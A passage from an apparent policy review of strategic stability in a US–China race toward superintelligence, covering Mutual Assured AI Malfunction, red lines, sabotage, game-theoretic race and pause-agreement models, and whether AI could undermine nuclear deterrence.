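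Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They add that states will not hurry to build inspection systems without a strong motive, which MAIM supplies. They are right that dropping MAIM would not improve visibility. But a data centre's size and heat reveal only its location. The same building could serve millions of ordinary customers or run many automated researchers, and MAIM depends on telling these uses apart in time.

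### Agreeing on a red line

Hendrycks and his co-authors propose drawing the line at an "intelligence recursion", meaning AI research that runs entirely without people, as opposed to research in which AI assists them. Hendrycks has given the example of thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research.

Many small steps separate AI assistance from full automation. MIRI calls this problem "salami slicing", as do Wildeford and Delaney, because a state can advance so gradually that no single step justifies an attack. AI already writes most of the code at the leading companies, as Amodei observed, and nobody treated that as a reason for war. If people at a laboratory still chose the experiments but approved 99 percent of what the AI suggested, a rival would find it hard to say whether the laboratory had crossed the line.

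The line may also come too late. David Abecassis, another critic whom Hendrycks and Khoja answer, thinks a recursion could finish in days or weeks. They respond that most projections give it months to years. A government that needs three months to notice a recursion, confirm it and decide what to do could act in time if the recursion took a year, but not if it took three weeks. If recursion does prove too fast, they say, states could use the same transparency measures to enforce earlier lines.

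MIRI would set the limit much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power that frontier AI requires. Outsiders can watch factories and large data centres more easily than research. But states would then be preventing advanced AI altogether, and losing many of its benefits, whereas Hendrycks and his co-authors want to stop only the destabilising projects.

Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that a red line need not be precise. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. Nobody knows exactly how destructive the attack would have to be, yet no rival has taken down the American power grid. Laws that use words like "reasonable" still constrain people. States could begin with a vague line and clarify it through regular talks, and if talks failed, a first act of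 sabotage would show that somebody had crossed it. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that "AGI" is too vague to work as a threshold.

The power grid is a weak parallel, however. Blacking out a country is sudden and plainly hostile, so people can recognise it without a definition. Companies automate research gradually and for ordinary commercial reasons, so a laboratory could cross a vague line without anyone there having decided to.

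### Stopping the project

The two sides disagree about this condition more than about the other three. Hendrycks and Khoja think states can already disrupt a rival's AI. They argue that the supply chain for the best chips is so fragile that a powerful state could block it for months or years, and that protecting everything would take time and money away from research.

MIRI replies that sabotage usually delays a project rather than making it fail. Developers monitor a model closely during training and can return to a saved copy if something goes wrong. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian equipment for enriching uranium, probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In two tabletop exercises about a race to superintelligence, *AI 2027* and *Superintelligence Rising*, players representing the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other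 in secret, which slowed both sides without stopping either. MIRI admits that this is a small sample. The results also reflect what the games' players and designers consider plausible more than what would happen.

The RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr made a broader objection in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). Mazarr repeats the main points in a later essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He argues that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. He also argues that a state could prevent such an attack if it reached superintelligence first, which gives it a reason to develop AI faster.

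Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr also noticed a problem with the incentives. A state that stops its project because of a threat loses the project, and so does a state that ignores the threat and suffers a successful attack. If the losses are the same, a threatened state may as well carry on and hope the attack fails.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that superintelligence is worth 100 to a state, sabotage works nine times out of ten, and a sabotaged state ends up only 5 worse off than if it had stopped voluntarily. Carrying on is then worth 5.5 more than stopping on average (10 minus 4.5), so even a 90 percent chance of failure does not deter the state. If the attack instead leads to a wider conflict that leaves the state 20 worse off, carrying on is worth 8 less than stopping (10 minus 18). MIRI concludes that MAIM would have to rely on punishment, which is more dangerous than simply denying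 a rival its project. It concedes that cautious leaders might give up a project that was very likely to fail, even when the average payoff favoured trying.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even against a state determined to race. That state would have to spend heavily on protection, which would leave less for research. It might also choose slower and safer methods if its rivals tied their threats specifically to a recursion. If it ignored every warning, the others would at least know its intentions. These benefits are real but smaller than the original promise that no power would dare to try.

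### Keeping the conflict small

An attack on a data centre may bring retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 American nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might rather risk American domination than nuclear war, in which case their threat of sabotage would not be credible. Hendrycks and Khoja had used the same kind of American threat to argue that vague red lines work. If such a threat deters attacks on the power grid, it could equally deter sabotage of American AI laboratories under MAIM.

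People would also have to change their minds about who the aggressor is. Today training an AI model is normal business, unlike launching missiles at a data centre. Rehman and his colleagues called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja say this description confuses self-defence with aggression, because the state trying to dominate everyone else is the one that upsets the peace. They argue that norms change, and give the example of mutual assured destruction, which would have sounded absurd to most people in 1930.

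The worst outcome Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr describe is a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watches the other's research almost to the point of paranoia and is ready to start a war over ambiguous signs. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to reduce that risk by discussing the escalation ladder in advance. They also think MAIM can work without knowing who carried out an attack, since the prospect of sabotage can deter whoever is responsible.

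That last point works for denial but is a problem for the ladder, whose lower steps are supposed to warn a rival that it has gone too far. If the rival's engineers mistake covert sabotage for a fault in their own equipment, the rival gets no warning, and if they blame the wrong country, it retaliates against that country.

Their most general defence is that states would turn to sabotage anyway, so it is better to organise it. Intelligence agencies and cyber commands already prepare for such work. But MIRI asks why nobody has yet seen open threats or sabotage, beyond export controls, to stop a rival's AI. Mazarr's explanation is that neither government seems to expect a sudden defeat. American officials assume that they are ahead and can stay there, and most reports on Chinese thinking describe a gradual contest in which using AI throughout the economy matters as much as having the best model.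 If that is right, the pressure to sabotage, which MAIM is supposed to channel, is still weak. A breakthrough could change this quickly.

### Riding out the transition

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller sorts the ways to avert an attack on AI development into three groups. A state can protect its facilities so that an attack looks futile, threaten to retaliate, or make peace more attractive by sharing information or technology. The threat to retaliate is the hardest of the three to make credible when the attack is small or secret, because the victim may not be able to prove who attacked.

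The AGI Rideout strategy, which Mueller wrote with David Frelinger, mainly emphasizes protection. Frelinger and Mueller fear an all-out race driven by the belief that whoever reaches AGI first will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They draw inspiration from the developments that stabilized the Cold War nuclear rivalry. In nuclear planning, to "ride out" an attack means to absorb it and still be able to respond, so nobody has to launch in haste.

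Under this strategy, the United States would make its AI industry more resilient, so that a rival would gain little from attacking it. The United States would also develop ways to counter new AI-enabled weapons, which would give it less reason to attack a rival's project before those weapons appeared. Suppose American intelligence learns that China is about to field a far better system for cyberattacks. The president can wait if hospitals, power stations and military networks can keep working through such an attack; otherwise, advisers will argue for disabling the system first.

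Frelinger and Mueller want to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes and to leave later leaders as many options as possible, rather than to win the race or slow it down. Their approach has an advantage over plans that need a correct forecast. But it is expensive, because the country has to prepare for weapons that nobody can yet describe, and a defence against one kind of attack may be useless against another.

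Mazarr proposes a related but separate plan called Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI. The United States would also gather as much intelligence as possible about other countries' AI programmes, keep investing so that it never fell decisively behind, and make its whole society better able to withstand AI-assisted attacks. He expects no single moment to give anyone total power, because superintelligence would arrive in many small steps, earlier in some fields than in others, and new discoveries would still need testing and new weapons would still need factories.

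Mazarr's aim of reassuring China through transparency conflicts with his proposal to hide and disperse parts of the American AI system. If China hid and dispersed parts of its own system, American intelligence would find it much harder to follow Chinese progress.

The two designs conflict over how far to protect AI projects, and a government cannot fully follow both at the same data centre. MAIM requires the projects to stay vulnerable, so Hendrycks and Khoja warn against protecting them in ways that could look like a drastic escalation. They expect an opaque and heavily protected race to cause panic. Mazarr argues that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War, when peace depended on neither side being able to strike first successfully.

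The central disagreement is about how suddenly AI might bring dominance. If automated research could turn a small lead into total superiority within months, a project that nobody can stop is frightening, and hardening it against attack may provoke the attack it was meant to prevent. Resilience then protects the leader's project without making anybody else feel safe. If progress is gradual, rivals have time to catch up or find a defence, and a fragile data centre mainly tempts them to attack, so resilience is the better choice.

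Some protection is sensible in either case, for example against criminals and terrorists. A government could also defend a data centre strongly and still admit inspectors, so resilience does not require secrecy. But inspectors who found an AI project out of control would have little power to stop it if its owner refused. MAIM gives outsiders some leverage in that situation, although using it could start a war.

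### States without frontier AI

Most countries could neither build superintelligence nor reliably sabotage somebody else's. They can join a bloc, which gives them access to good models and perhaps military protection, but they would then depend on its leader, and a leader strong enough to dominate its enemies could dominate its allies too. Hendrycks and Khoja note that even allies would have reason for grave concern if a state automated its AI research, since they would also suffer from a loss of control. An ally might therefore ask for a say in safety decisions, or for computing power on its own soil, while the leader still needs its support.

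A country can also hedge by avoiding dependence on any one supplier. Open models, which anyone can download and run, make this easier. Mazarr reports that Chinese experts see such models as a way to gain global influence, even though they are less powerful than the best closed ones. A hedging country keeps its freedom but usually works with weaker systems, and in a crisis both sides may demand that it pick a side.

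Several middle-sized countries could pool money, electricity and researchers in a joint project. The members would have to agree on who controls the most capable models, whether one government can veto their military use, and where the computers are located. A project that uses imported chips would still depend on whoever makes or licenses them.

In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) compares AI competition to an event with several disciplines and suggests that resilience could let countries that lose the race to the most advanced AI pull ahead later. A state that adopts AI more slowly but keeps its banks and hospitals running when systems fail might end up stronger than one that deploys everything at once. This approach is sound if the contest is long and gradual, but it helps little if the country that wins the race can disarm all the others.

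Weak states are not always cautious. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that Russia, with its limited AI industry, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their best models. Theft would restore a balance less violently. In a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's essay, a defender of MAIM counts theft as a kind of maiming attack, because it narrows the gap between states without destroying anything.

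### What a balance leaves unsolved

To keep a balance, governments need some idea of how strong each side is. AI strength is harder to measure than a missile arsenal because it depends on chips, electricity, researchers, data, the quality of the models and how well armed forces use them, and there is no agreed way to combine these factors. A country with half as many chips as its rival but more efficient methods might be equally strong, and outsiders might not know it.

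A lead in time is equally hard to interpret. Wildeford and Delaney put China about six months behind the United States from 2022 to 2025, and take this as a reason to doubt that either will dominate. Hendrycks and Khoja reply, much as Aschenbrenner would, that automated research could widen a gap of months. The uneven progress that Mazarr describes also complicates the comparison, because two countries could be equal on average while one was far ahead in cyberattack and the other in drone production, and each might think the other was winning.

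Additional powers make misjudgement more likely. Five states have ten relationships to manage instead of the one between two states, and each pair needs its own understanding of red lines and warnings. To use invented figures, if each pair independently had a 2 percent chance of a serious misjudgement in a given year, the chance of at least one would be 2 percent with two states and about 18 percent with five. Extra powers can help by uniting against any state that gets too strong, but they also make anonymous sabotage much harder to interpret, since a victim among five states would have four suspects instead of one.

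The major powers may not want a balance at all. MIRI points out that China clearly intends to use an advantage in science and technology to match or surpass the United States in every area of international achievement, while the United States might use AI to defend Western values against a rising China. Wildeford and Delaney warn that accepting MAIM would lock in the present distribution of power and give up the chance of a more democratic world order. A president who negotiated on those terms might also look weak at home, even if the deal served the country.

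Equality between states also doesn't protect anyone from terrorists. James Fearon expects mutual nuclear vulnerability to survive AGI, and worries more that AI will help small groups make biological, chemical or radiological weapons and turn societies against themselves. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose dealing with this danger separately, by restricting who can get advanced chips and models.

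Accidents are a similar problem. A balance can stop one state from exploiting another's weakness, but it does not make either state's AI safe. Close rivals are also under as much pressure to neglect safety as countries in an open race. MAIM might help if the threat of sabotage made fully automated research unattractive to everyone. Otherwise, two equal rivals could still each lose control of the AI they build.

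## What mathematical models say about racing, attack and agreement

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. A modeller names the players, lists what each can do, and gives each player a payoff for every combination of choices, a number that is higher the more that player likes the result. In a Nash equilibrium, no player could do better by changing only its own choice. Game theory can show which beliefs about AI lead to a race, an attack or an agreement, but it cannot show how dangerous AI is, because the modeller has to supply that estimate.

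### How a race affects safety

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman built an early model of an AI race in which rival teams each choose how many safety precautions to take. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, explain that the choice depends on how capable the teams are, how hostile they are to each other, and how much they know. As an invented example, suppose each unit of precaution slows a team by one unit. A team with 8 units of ability can take nearly 3 units of precaution and still beat a rival with 5, but it can take less than half a unit against a rival with 7.5. Abraham and colleagues object that the model does not explain why the teams invest in the race at all.

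*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) models states that must trade safety against performance as they develop a powerful new military technology. A disaster would hurt all of them. In the model, a race is usually more dangerous when it is more decisive, meaning that a small lead in performance raises the chance of victory by more. If a small lead raises that chance from 50 to 55 percent, a government may prefer to spend more time on testing. If it raises the chance to 95 percent, few governments would wait. Aschenbrenner's claim that a lead of months could settle everything describes a very decisive race, so leaders who believe him have more reason to cut corners on safety.

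In this model, states compete less when they learn they are far apart in the race and harder when they learn they are close. This weakens Sarah Kreps's case for openness, because publishing test results could calm a lopsided race but intensify a close one. Governments would have to decide whether to share information before knowing which effect it would have.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* models when states will deploy a technology whose risks they have not yet learned to limit. It concludes that a lagging state will wait until it has caught up before using the risky technology, provided the rivals are only moderately hostile or the lagging state is not very capable. China is a capable follower in AI, so on this model much depends on how hostile the Chinese and US governments are to each other.

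### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum chose the payoffs in their table of racing and restraint directly, whereas Abraham and colleagues derive theirs from a few quantities. In their model, two identical countries choose at the same time between a normal pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety, and exactly one of them will develop AGI. The country that develops it receives *A* and the other receives *B*. If only one country accelerates, the slower one's chance of developing AGI falls from one half to *x*. If either accelerates, both lose *c*, the expected harm from AGI developed in a hurry.

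A country that accelerates alone therefore gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) from its better chance of being first, and loses *c*. With the invented values *A* = 10, *B* = 2 and *x* = 0.25, the gain is 2. The table gives one country's payoffs when the harm, *c*, is smaller than this gain and when it is larger.

| | Rival holds back | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back, harm of 1 | 6 | 3 |
| Accelerate, harm of 1 | 7 | 5 |
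| Hold back, harm of 3 | 6 | 1 |
| Accelerate, harm of 3 | 5 | 3 |

When the harm is 1, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, so both countries accelerate and get 5 each, although they would get 6 each if both held back. When the harm is 3, each country should do what it expects its rival to do, whether that is holding back or accelerating. This is a trust dilemma, traditionally called the stag hunt, which the research agenda *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* lists among the classic social dilemmas.

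Under these payoffs, a country should hold back if the probability that its rival will hold back is greater than the gain from speed divided by the harm. With a gain of 2 and a harm of 3, the required probability is two thirds, and with a harm of 20 it is only 10 percent. Governments that are very afraid of rushed AI can therefore hold back with less trust in each other. But both have to be afraid, and each has to know that the other is. If China puts the harm at 3 while the United States puts it at 1, the United States will accelerate, and China will accelerate because it expects this.

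The result depends on the assumption that two hurried projects are no more dangerous than one. Under this assumption, a country whose rival has accelerated cannot reduce the harm by holding back, so it may as well race. If a second hurried project would add more harm than the country would gain from speed, the country would do better to hold back even against a racing rival. Abraham and colleagues mention this case as a possible extension of their model.

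Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that superintelligence would create a trust dilemma even if advocates of racing are right about its power. They grant that it would give a decisive military advantage, and that states are well informed and care most about survival. But an AI that could defeat a superpower's armed forces would also threaten the state that built it if that state lost control. Rival states would have good reason to attack the project first, and whoever controlled the AI could overthrow democracy at home. A higher value for the prize in the table therefore requires a higher value for the harm.

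This is a strong reply to people who describe superintelligence as all-powerful but give little thought to its risks, but it does not prove that the harm exceeds the gain. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely a loss of control is. A government that thought it very unlikely, and expected no attack, could still be in a prisoner's dilemma. They also do not argue against seeking an ordinary technological advantage, which they think a country can do without racing to superintelligence.

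Root starts from a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Cooperation would bring the highest economic growth, but each side prefers to sabotage the other, so both do and they lose that growth. This poses a problem for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, which Hendrycks and colleagues designed so that the threat of sabotage would discourage bids for dominance. Adding "wonder weapons", repeated rounds or the possibility of a pre-emptive strike makes the rivalry worse. Cooperation becomes possible only when Root includes risks that build up over time, such as misuse, misalignment and the spread of the technology.

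Repeated rounds usually help players cooperate, because they can punish cheating in the next round. Abraham and colleagues point out that AGI would end the game, so there may be no next round. In their repeated version, the countries earn ordinary profits from AI in every round before AGI arrives. If the prisoner's dilemma above is repeated this way, with each country choosing one pace and keeping to it, and AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round, holding back together is stable as long as it earns a country at least 0.11 more per round than accelerating alone. At a 50 percent chance, the difference has to be at least 1. An agreement is therefore easier to keep while AGI still seems far off.

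A country would probably not earn more by going slowly than by racing ahead alone, since better models sell better. An agreement to go slowly is easier to sustain if each country threatens to accelerate for good after the other's first violation. If AGI is distant enough, the agreement then holds as long as both countries earn more in the meantime by going slowly together than by racing together. But the threat works only if each country can tell that the other has cheated.

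### Why a declining state might attack

Two states can fight even when they fully know each other's strength and aims. The standard account, Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), attributes such wars to a shift in power that both sides can see coming. An example with invented numbers shows how this happens.

A declining state and a rising state share something worth 100 this year and another 100 next year. If the declining state attacks now, it has an 80 percent chance of winning everything in both years, and each side loses 20 in the fighting. Attacking is then worth 140 to the declining state (160 minus 20) and leaves the rising state with 20 (40 minus 20). Both would be better off with a peaceful division that gave the declining state 150 and the rising state 50.

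The rising state can hand over at most 100 this year, so it would have to promise another 50 for next year. By then, the declining state would have only a 10 percent chance of winning a war and would suffer losses of 10 by fighting it. Fighting would be worth nothing to it, so the rising state would have no reason to keep its promise. Peace is therefore worth at most 100 to the declining state, less than the 140 it expects from attacking now, so it attacks.

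A declining state attacks when fighting now is worth more than the most it can get today plus what it can still secure later with its remaining strength. Several changes can prevent the war. If better protection reduced the chance of a successful attack from 80 to 50 percent, fighting would be worth only 80, and the declining state would accept 100. If its chance of winning next year fell only to 60 percent, it could count on another 50 then, and peace would again be better. The rising state could also give the declining state something today that keeps its value, such as technology that strengthens its defences.

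The first remedy supports the AGI Rideout strategy, because an attack on a well-protected AI industry is unlikely to succeed. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction deliberately keeps the chance of a successful attack high, so it has to prevent war by stopping the shift in power instead.

### Promises of restraint

Patell and Guest study whether a rising state can prevent such an attack by showing that it would not abuse its power. In their model, State A is about to gain a decisive advantage. A knows whether it is restrained or aggressive, but State B does not. A gives up *m* to send a signal, and B then attacks or waits. If B waits, A gains the advantage and decides whether to use it against B. Each side loses *c* in a war, and an aggressive A would gain *V*<sub>D</sub> from dominating B.

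State B learns nothing from state A's signal of restraint if the signal costs A the same whatever A does later, whether A bears that cost once or in instalments. An aggressive state wants to avoid being attacked before it is ready, so it will accept any cost that a restrained state would accept.

A penalty for breaking the promise can work, as can a deposit that A gets back by keeping its word, but the amount has to be at least *V*<sub>D</sub>, everything an aggressive state could gain from domination. Public embarrassment is unlikely to be that large a penalty. Even when the amount is large enough, restrained and aggressive states send the same signal in the basic version, so B still does not know which kind it faces. B can wait safely because neither kind would profit from an attack.

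Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy the chips if the United States broke a promise. But losing them might matter little to the United States if powerful AI had made it vastly richer, and if it had a decisive advantage, it might take them back by force.

Another possibility is to build weapons that can fire only in response to an attack, so no penalty is needed. Rivals would have to be sure that no second arsenal existed without the restriction and that nobody could fool the sensors that detect an attack. A simpler lock that disables a missile when it enters foreign airspace would be harder to fool.

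The model can also include the risk that A's leaders or aims change. Suppose a restrained A becomes aggressive with probability *p*, domination would harm B by *V*<sub>B</sub>, and war would harm it by *c*. B then waits only if *p* is no greater than *c*/*V*<sub>B</sub>. It will tolerate a risk of up to 20 percent if it thinks domination would be five times as bad as war, and up to 90 percent if it expects a nuclear war that would be 90 percent as bad as domination.

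B's doubts reduce the risk further. Suppose B thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50 percent chance that A would get it if it is possible, and a 60 percent chance that A would then abuse it. The overall risk that A gains and abuses such an advantage is only 15 percent, so B would wait even in the first case. This is reassuring about the present, but a breakthrough that removed either of the first two doubts would double the risk to 30 percent, and in that case B would attack.

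### Inspections that reveal too much

Rivals can inspect each other instead of relying on promises, but Coe and Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that the openness that proves a state is complying can also put its security at risk. In their account, each state would gain from mutual limits, and chooses whether to limit its weapons and how much to let the other side see. An inspector who counts the chips in a data centre might also learn how its owner trains models, or where a missile would do the most damage.

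An agreement therefore needs enough transparency to catch cheating, but not so much that the inspected state would be safer without a deal. If catching cheating requires more transparency than a state can tolerate, arms control fails even though both sides want it. Katzke and Futerman are optimistic because they expect a superintelligence project to be separate from the rest of the economy and easy to distinguish from civilian AI. Today's leading laboratories don't fit that description well, since they use the same kinds of chips for research and for serving customers.

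### An agreement with a deadline

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how long two rivals could keep an agreement to pause frontier AI. Gan intends the model to test proposals such as the AI Futures Project's Plan A, in which the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race, pause in 2035 and restart in 2040.

The model has a leader and a follower that is six months behind. The follower improves through its own research and by picking up the leader's ideas, which Gan calls diffusion. If the leader stops, the follower at first catches up quickly because it has a lot to copy. It then slows down and has to rely on its own research. When its own research runs at constant speed, the time it needs to catch up is

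*T* = ln(1 + *u*) / *δ*

where *δ* is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month, and *u* is the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research at the moment the leader stops. In the main example, the follower needs 12 months to catch a halted leader, twice its original lag. Gan did not measure this. Both the six months and the 12 months come from the AI Futures Project, and Gan worked backwards to the conclusion that diffusion supplies 81 percent of the follower's initial progress.

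A leader could therefore pause alone for up to a year. In the example, this reduces the probability of a global catastrophe from 80 percent, when both countries race, to 29 percent. A joint pause of the same length reduces it to 27 percent. But a joint pause can last longer, and one of 24 months reduces the probability to 7 percent. These results all assume that the first country to finish can end the danger from the other's AI. If it cannot, a 24-month joint pause still leaves a 79 percent chance of catastrophe.

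During a joint pause, both countries stop improving their AI but continue safety research. The gap between them stays the same, while each keeps acquiring chips and doubles its computing power every six months. A follower that starts to cheat late in the pause has more computing power than one that starts early, so it catches up faster. This shortens the leader's response window, the time it has to detect the cheating and restart its own programme.

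Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. If one country cheats and its rival does not respond, the cheater gets 3.2 and the rival gets 0.6. Inspections reduce the temptation to cheat, because a cheater caught in time gets only 1.0. A 32 percent chance of being caught in time lowers the average payoff from cheating to 2.5, the same as complying. If there is less time to catch a cheater, inspectors must work faster to keep that chance at 32 percent, which costs more. Neither country will spend more than 1.5 on monitoring, because that is all it gains from the agreement.

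| Month of the pause | Months a cheating follower needs to catch up | Payoff from the agreement after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.70 |

Racing is worth 1.0, so the agreement can be sustained until month 18.9, when the response window has shrunk to 6.9 months. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement can be sustained until month 31.8. After that, the planned 36-month pause would end before a side that cheated could catch up. If monitoring costs twice as much, no agreement is possible at any time. If restarting the leader's programme is delayed by two months, the agreement can be sustained only until month 10.9. If the agreement also commits the follower to match the leader's safety research, cooperation becomes more valuable, and the agreement can be sustained until month 25.5.

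The dates are less precise than they look because the inputs are illustrative. Gan states that the figures for how much the countries value survival and control are not based on evidence. The paper dates from November 2026, so other researchers have had little time to test it. Gan used the AI system Claude to derive and check the algebra and to write the simulation code, and checked all the output.

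A "supportable" agreement may also be weaker than it sounds. If the chance of detection is 32 percent, a country that cheats will go undetected 68 percent of the time. By Gan's formula, reducing this to 10 percent at the start of the pause would take about six times as much monitoring, which is roughly three and a half times the most that either country would pay for.

The payoffs also assume a much smaller danger than the rest of the example. When Gan uses the example's own probabilities of catastrophe, the agreement works only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Before month 6.1, the leader would rather let cheating continue than restart such a dangerous race, so its threat to restart is not credible. Safety research during the pause eventually lowers the danger enough to make the threat credible.

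Another questionable assumption is that a country loses its strategic position as soon as its rival overtakes it. In the main example, a follower could cheat for all 36 months and overtake the paused leader, yet the leader would still be first to reach AI better than the top human experts. A temporary lead matters only if the follower can use it while it lasts.

This model counts only the resources spent on monitoring, so it leaves out the danger Coe and Vaynman describe, that inspections expose secrets. In a simple version that adds this danger, the agreement would last only until about month 12 if the exposed secrets were worth 0.3 to each country. If they were worth more than about 0.64, the countries would never sign. These figures are invented, like Gan's payoffs, but they show that a modest loss of security could shorten the agreement considerably.

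### How large a gap is safest?

Powell's argument suggests that close rivals are less likely to fight, because a state that expects to fall far behind has a reason to attack. Katzke and Futerman likewise think a country can race without a serious risk of war if its rivals believe they might still win, which requires a close contest.

In Gan's model, unequal rivals can reach an agreement more easily than equal ones. A follower that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader can catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12. Deterring it from cheating takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. No agreement is possible at the original cost of monitoring, but one could at least begin if that cost were halved. If the two countries also have equally good AI, one that cheats takes the lead immediately. Whether they can make an agreement then depends on how long a lead must be to be decisive.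 They cannot make one if six months is enough, but if it takes 12 months, they can keep one until month 12.4.

A balance of power therefore makes a preventive attack less attractive but arms control harder to enforce. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) finds a similar tension in a model where the lagging state gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards for being ahead are high, the two can avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too large nor too small.

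Policies meant to protect a lead have mixed effects. In Gan's model, halving diffusion, which better security at AI laboratories might do, extends the catch-up time from 12 to 14.9 months. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, as chip controls might, extends it to 13.3 months. Both measures give the leader more time to respond to cheating on an agreement. Without an agreement, they also make the follower fall behind faster, which is the situation in which a declining state attacks in Powell's model.

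Separating the size of the gap from its growth makes the two arguments easier to reconcile. A declining state attacks because it expects to be weaker next year. An agreement that holds the gap steady removes that reason and still leaves the leader time to respond. But the follower would have to accept second place, and the bargain becomes less attractive to it as the leader's advantage grows. In Gan's main example, each country would win half of the control in a race. If the leader would win 55 percent instead, the deadline falls from month 18.9 to month 10.8, because the follower has less to gain from cooperating.

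More chips also make it easier for the leader to break the agreement. The follower may see this hidden strength grow every month and fear an attack, even though neither country's AI has changed. In Gan's model, the response window shrinks only because compute keeps growing. If compute doubles every three months instead of every six, the deadline moves from month 18.9 to 10.9. A pause that also froze each country's compute would avoid this deadline, but it would restrict ordinary commercial AI and require each side to let the other count its chips.

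## Whether AI could defeat a nuclear deterrent

Models of an AI race have to assume how much the winner could do to the loser. If the loser has nuclear weapons, that depends mostly on whether it can still retaliate. A country with much better AI might have a larger economy, better drones and better spies, but it could not safely invade a rival that could still destroy several of its cities. A commentary from the think tank LawAI concludes that if AGI leaves nuclear deterrence intact, the winner of the race will not "rule the world". If AGI threatens deterrence, everyone is in danger whoever wins, because countries will take great risks to keep their ability to retaliate.

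In his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match and conflict between nuclear powers to an auction. The stronger wrestler can win even if the weaker one cares more about the result. In the auction, each state bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so a weaker state can win if it cares more. Sam Winter-Levy, interviewed with Nikita Lalwani by 80,000 Hours, gave the example of Russia. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet the United States has limited leverage over Russia on matters that Russian leaders consider vital.

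AI could make a country much stronger militarily without enabling it to defeat a rival's nuclear deterrent. To do that, the country would have to destroy its rival's nuclear weapons, cut them off from the leaders who give the orders, or stop the missiles in flight. Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, argues in a June 2026 article for the magazine AI Frontiers that AI could make a successful counterforce strike feasible by the mid-2030s. Fearon, Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect countermeasures to preserve deterrence.

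### The argument from cost

Pimpale's article lists six things an attacker must do at once. It must prevent the enemy from launching on warning, which means firing as soon as sensors report an attack. It must destroy the submarines, mobile launchers and missile silos, and stop any surviving missiles. Its leaders must also overcome the taboo against using nuclear weapons. Pimpale thinks that physics allows all of this but that the expense has prevented it.

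Pimpale explains the expense of missile defence with the cost-exchange ratio, which compares the price of a weapon with the price of neutralising it. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the side building missiles can always afford to overwhelm the defence. If AI reduced the interceptor's price to $100,000 while the rival still paid $1 million per missile, defence would become the better investment. But that example requires a hundredfold saving, and he forecasts roughly a tenfold one, which would only make the two prices equal.

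Even a tenfold saving is ambitious. Pimpale looked at the accounts of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly, which spend 28 to 48 percent of their money on research and development and 21 to 22 percent on administration. If AI eliminated both costs, spending would fall by about 50 to 70 percent. A tenfold saving would also require the remaining production costs to fall by roughly 70 to 80 percent.

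Pimpale expects production to get cheaper too, because it includes a lot of office work and overpriced parts. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to work out which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000 although its materials may cost only a few thousand. But in his longer assessment, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, he also calls mass production the main technical uncertainty. Much of what experienced factory workers know isn't written down, so an AI couldn't learn it from documents.

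### Finding submarines

An attacker would have to search tens of millions of square miles of ocean and find every submarine at the same time. Seawater blocks radar. Low-frequency sound travels a long way, but the sea is noisy and modern submarines are extremely quiet. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that submarines sometimes collide underwater because neither crew has detected the other.

AI might help find submarines by combining weak signals from sonar recordings, magnetic readings and satellite radar images of the faint wakes that submarines leave on the surface. Underwater drones could then follow the submarines it found. Pimpale would add satellites carrying lidar, which measures reflected laser light and can detect submarines down to about 200 metres.

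Each sensor has physical limits. Clouds block lidar, and sea ice blocks both lidar and radar. A submarine leaves a weaker wake when it moves slower and deeper, and its magnetic signal fades with the cube of distance, so doubling the distance cuts the signal to an eighth. Pimpale accepts that no single method would be enough, but he thinks a country with a sufficient lead in AI could build a system that combines several in two to four years, whereas a new class of submarine would take at least five to seven years even with AI doing most of the design work.

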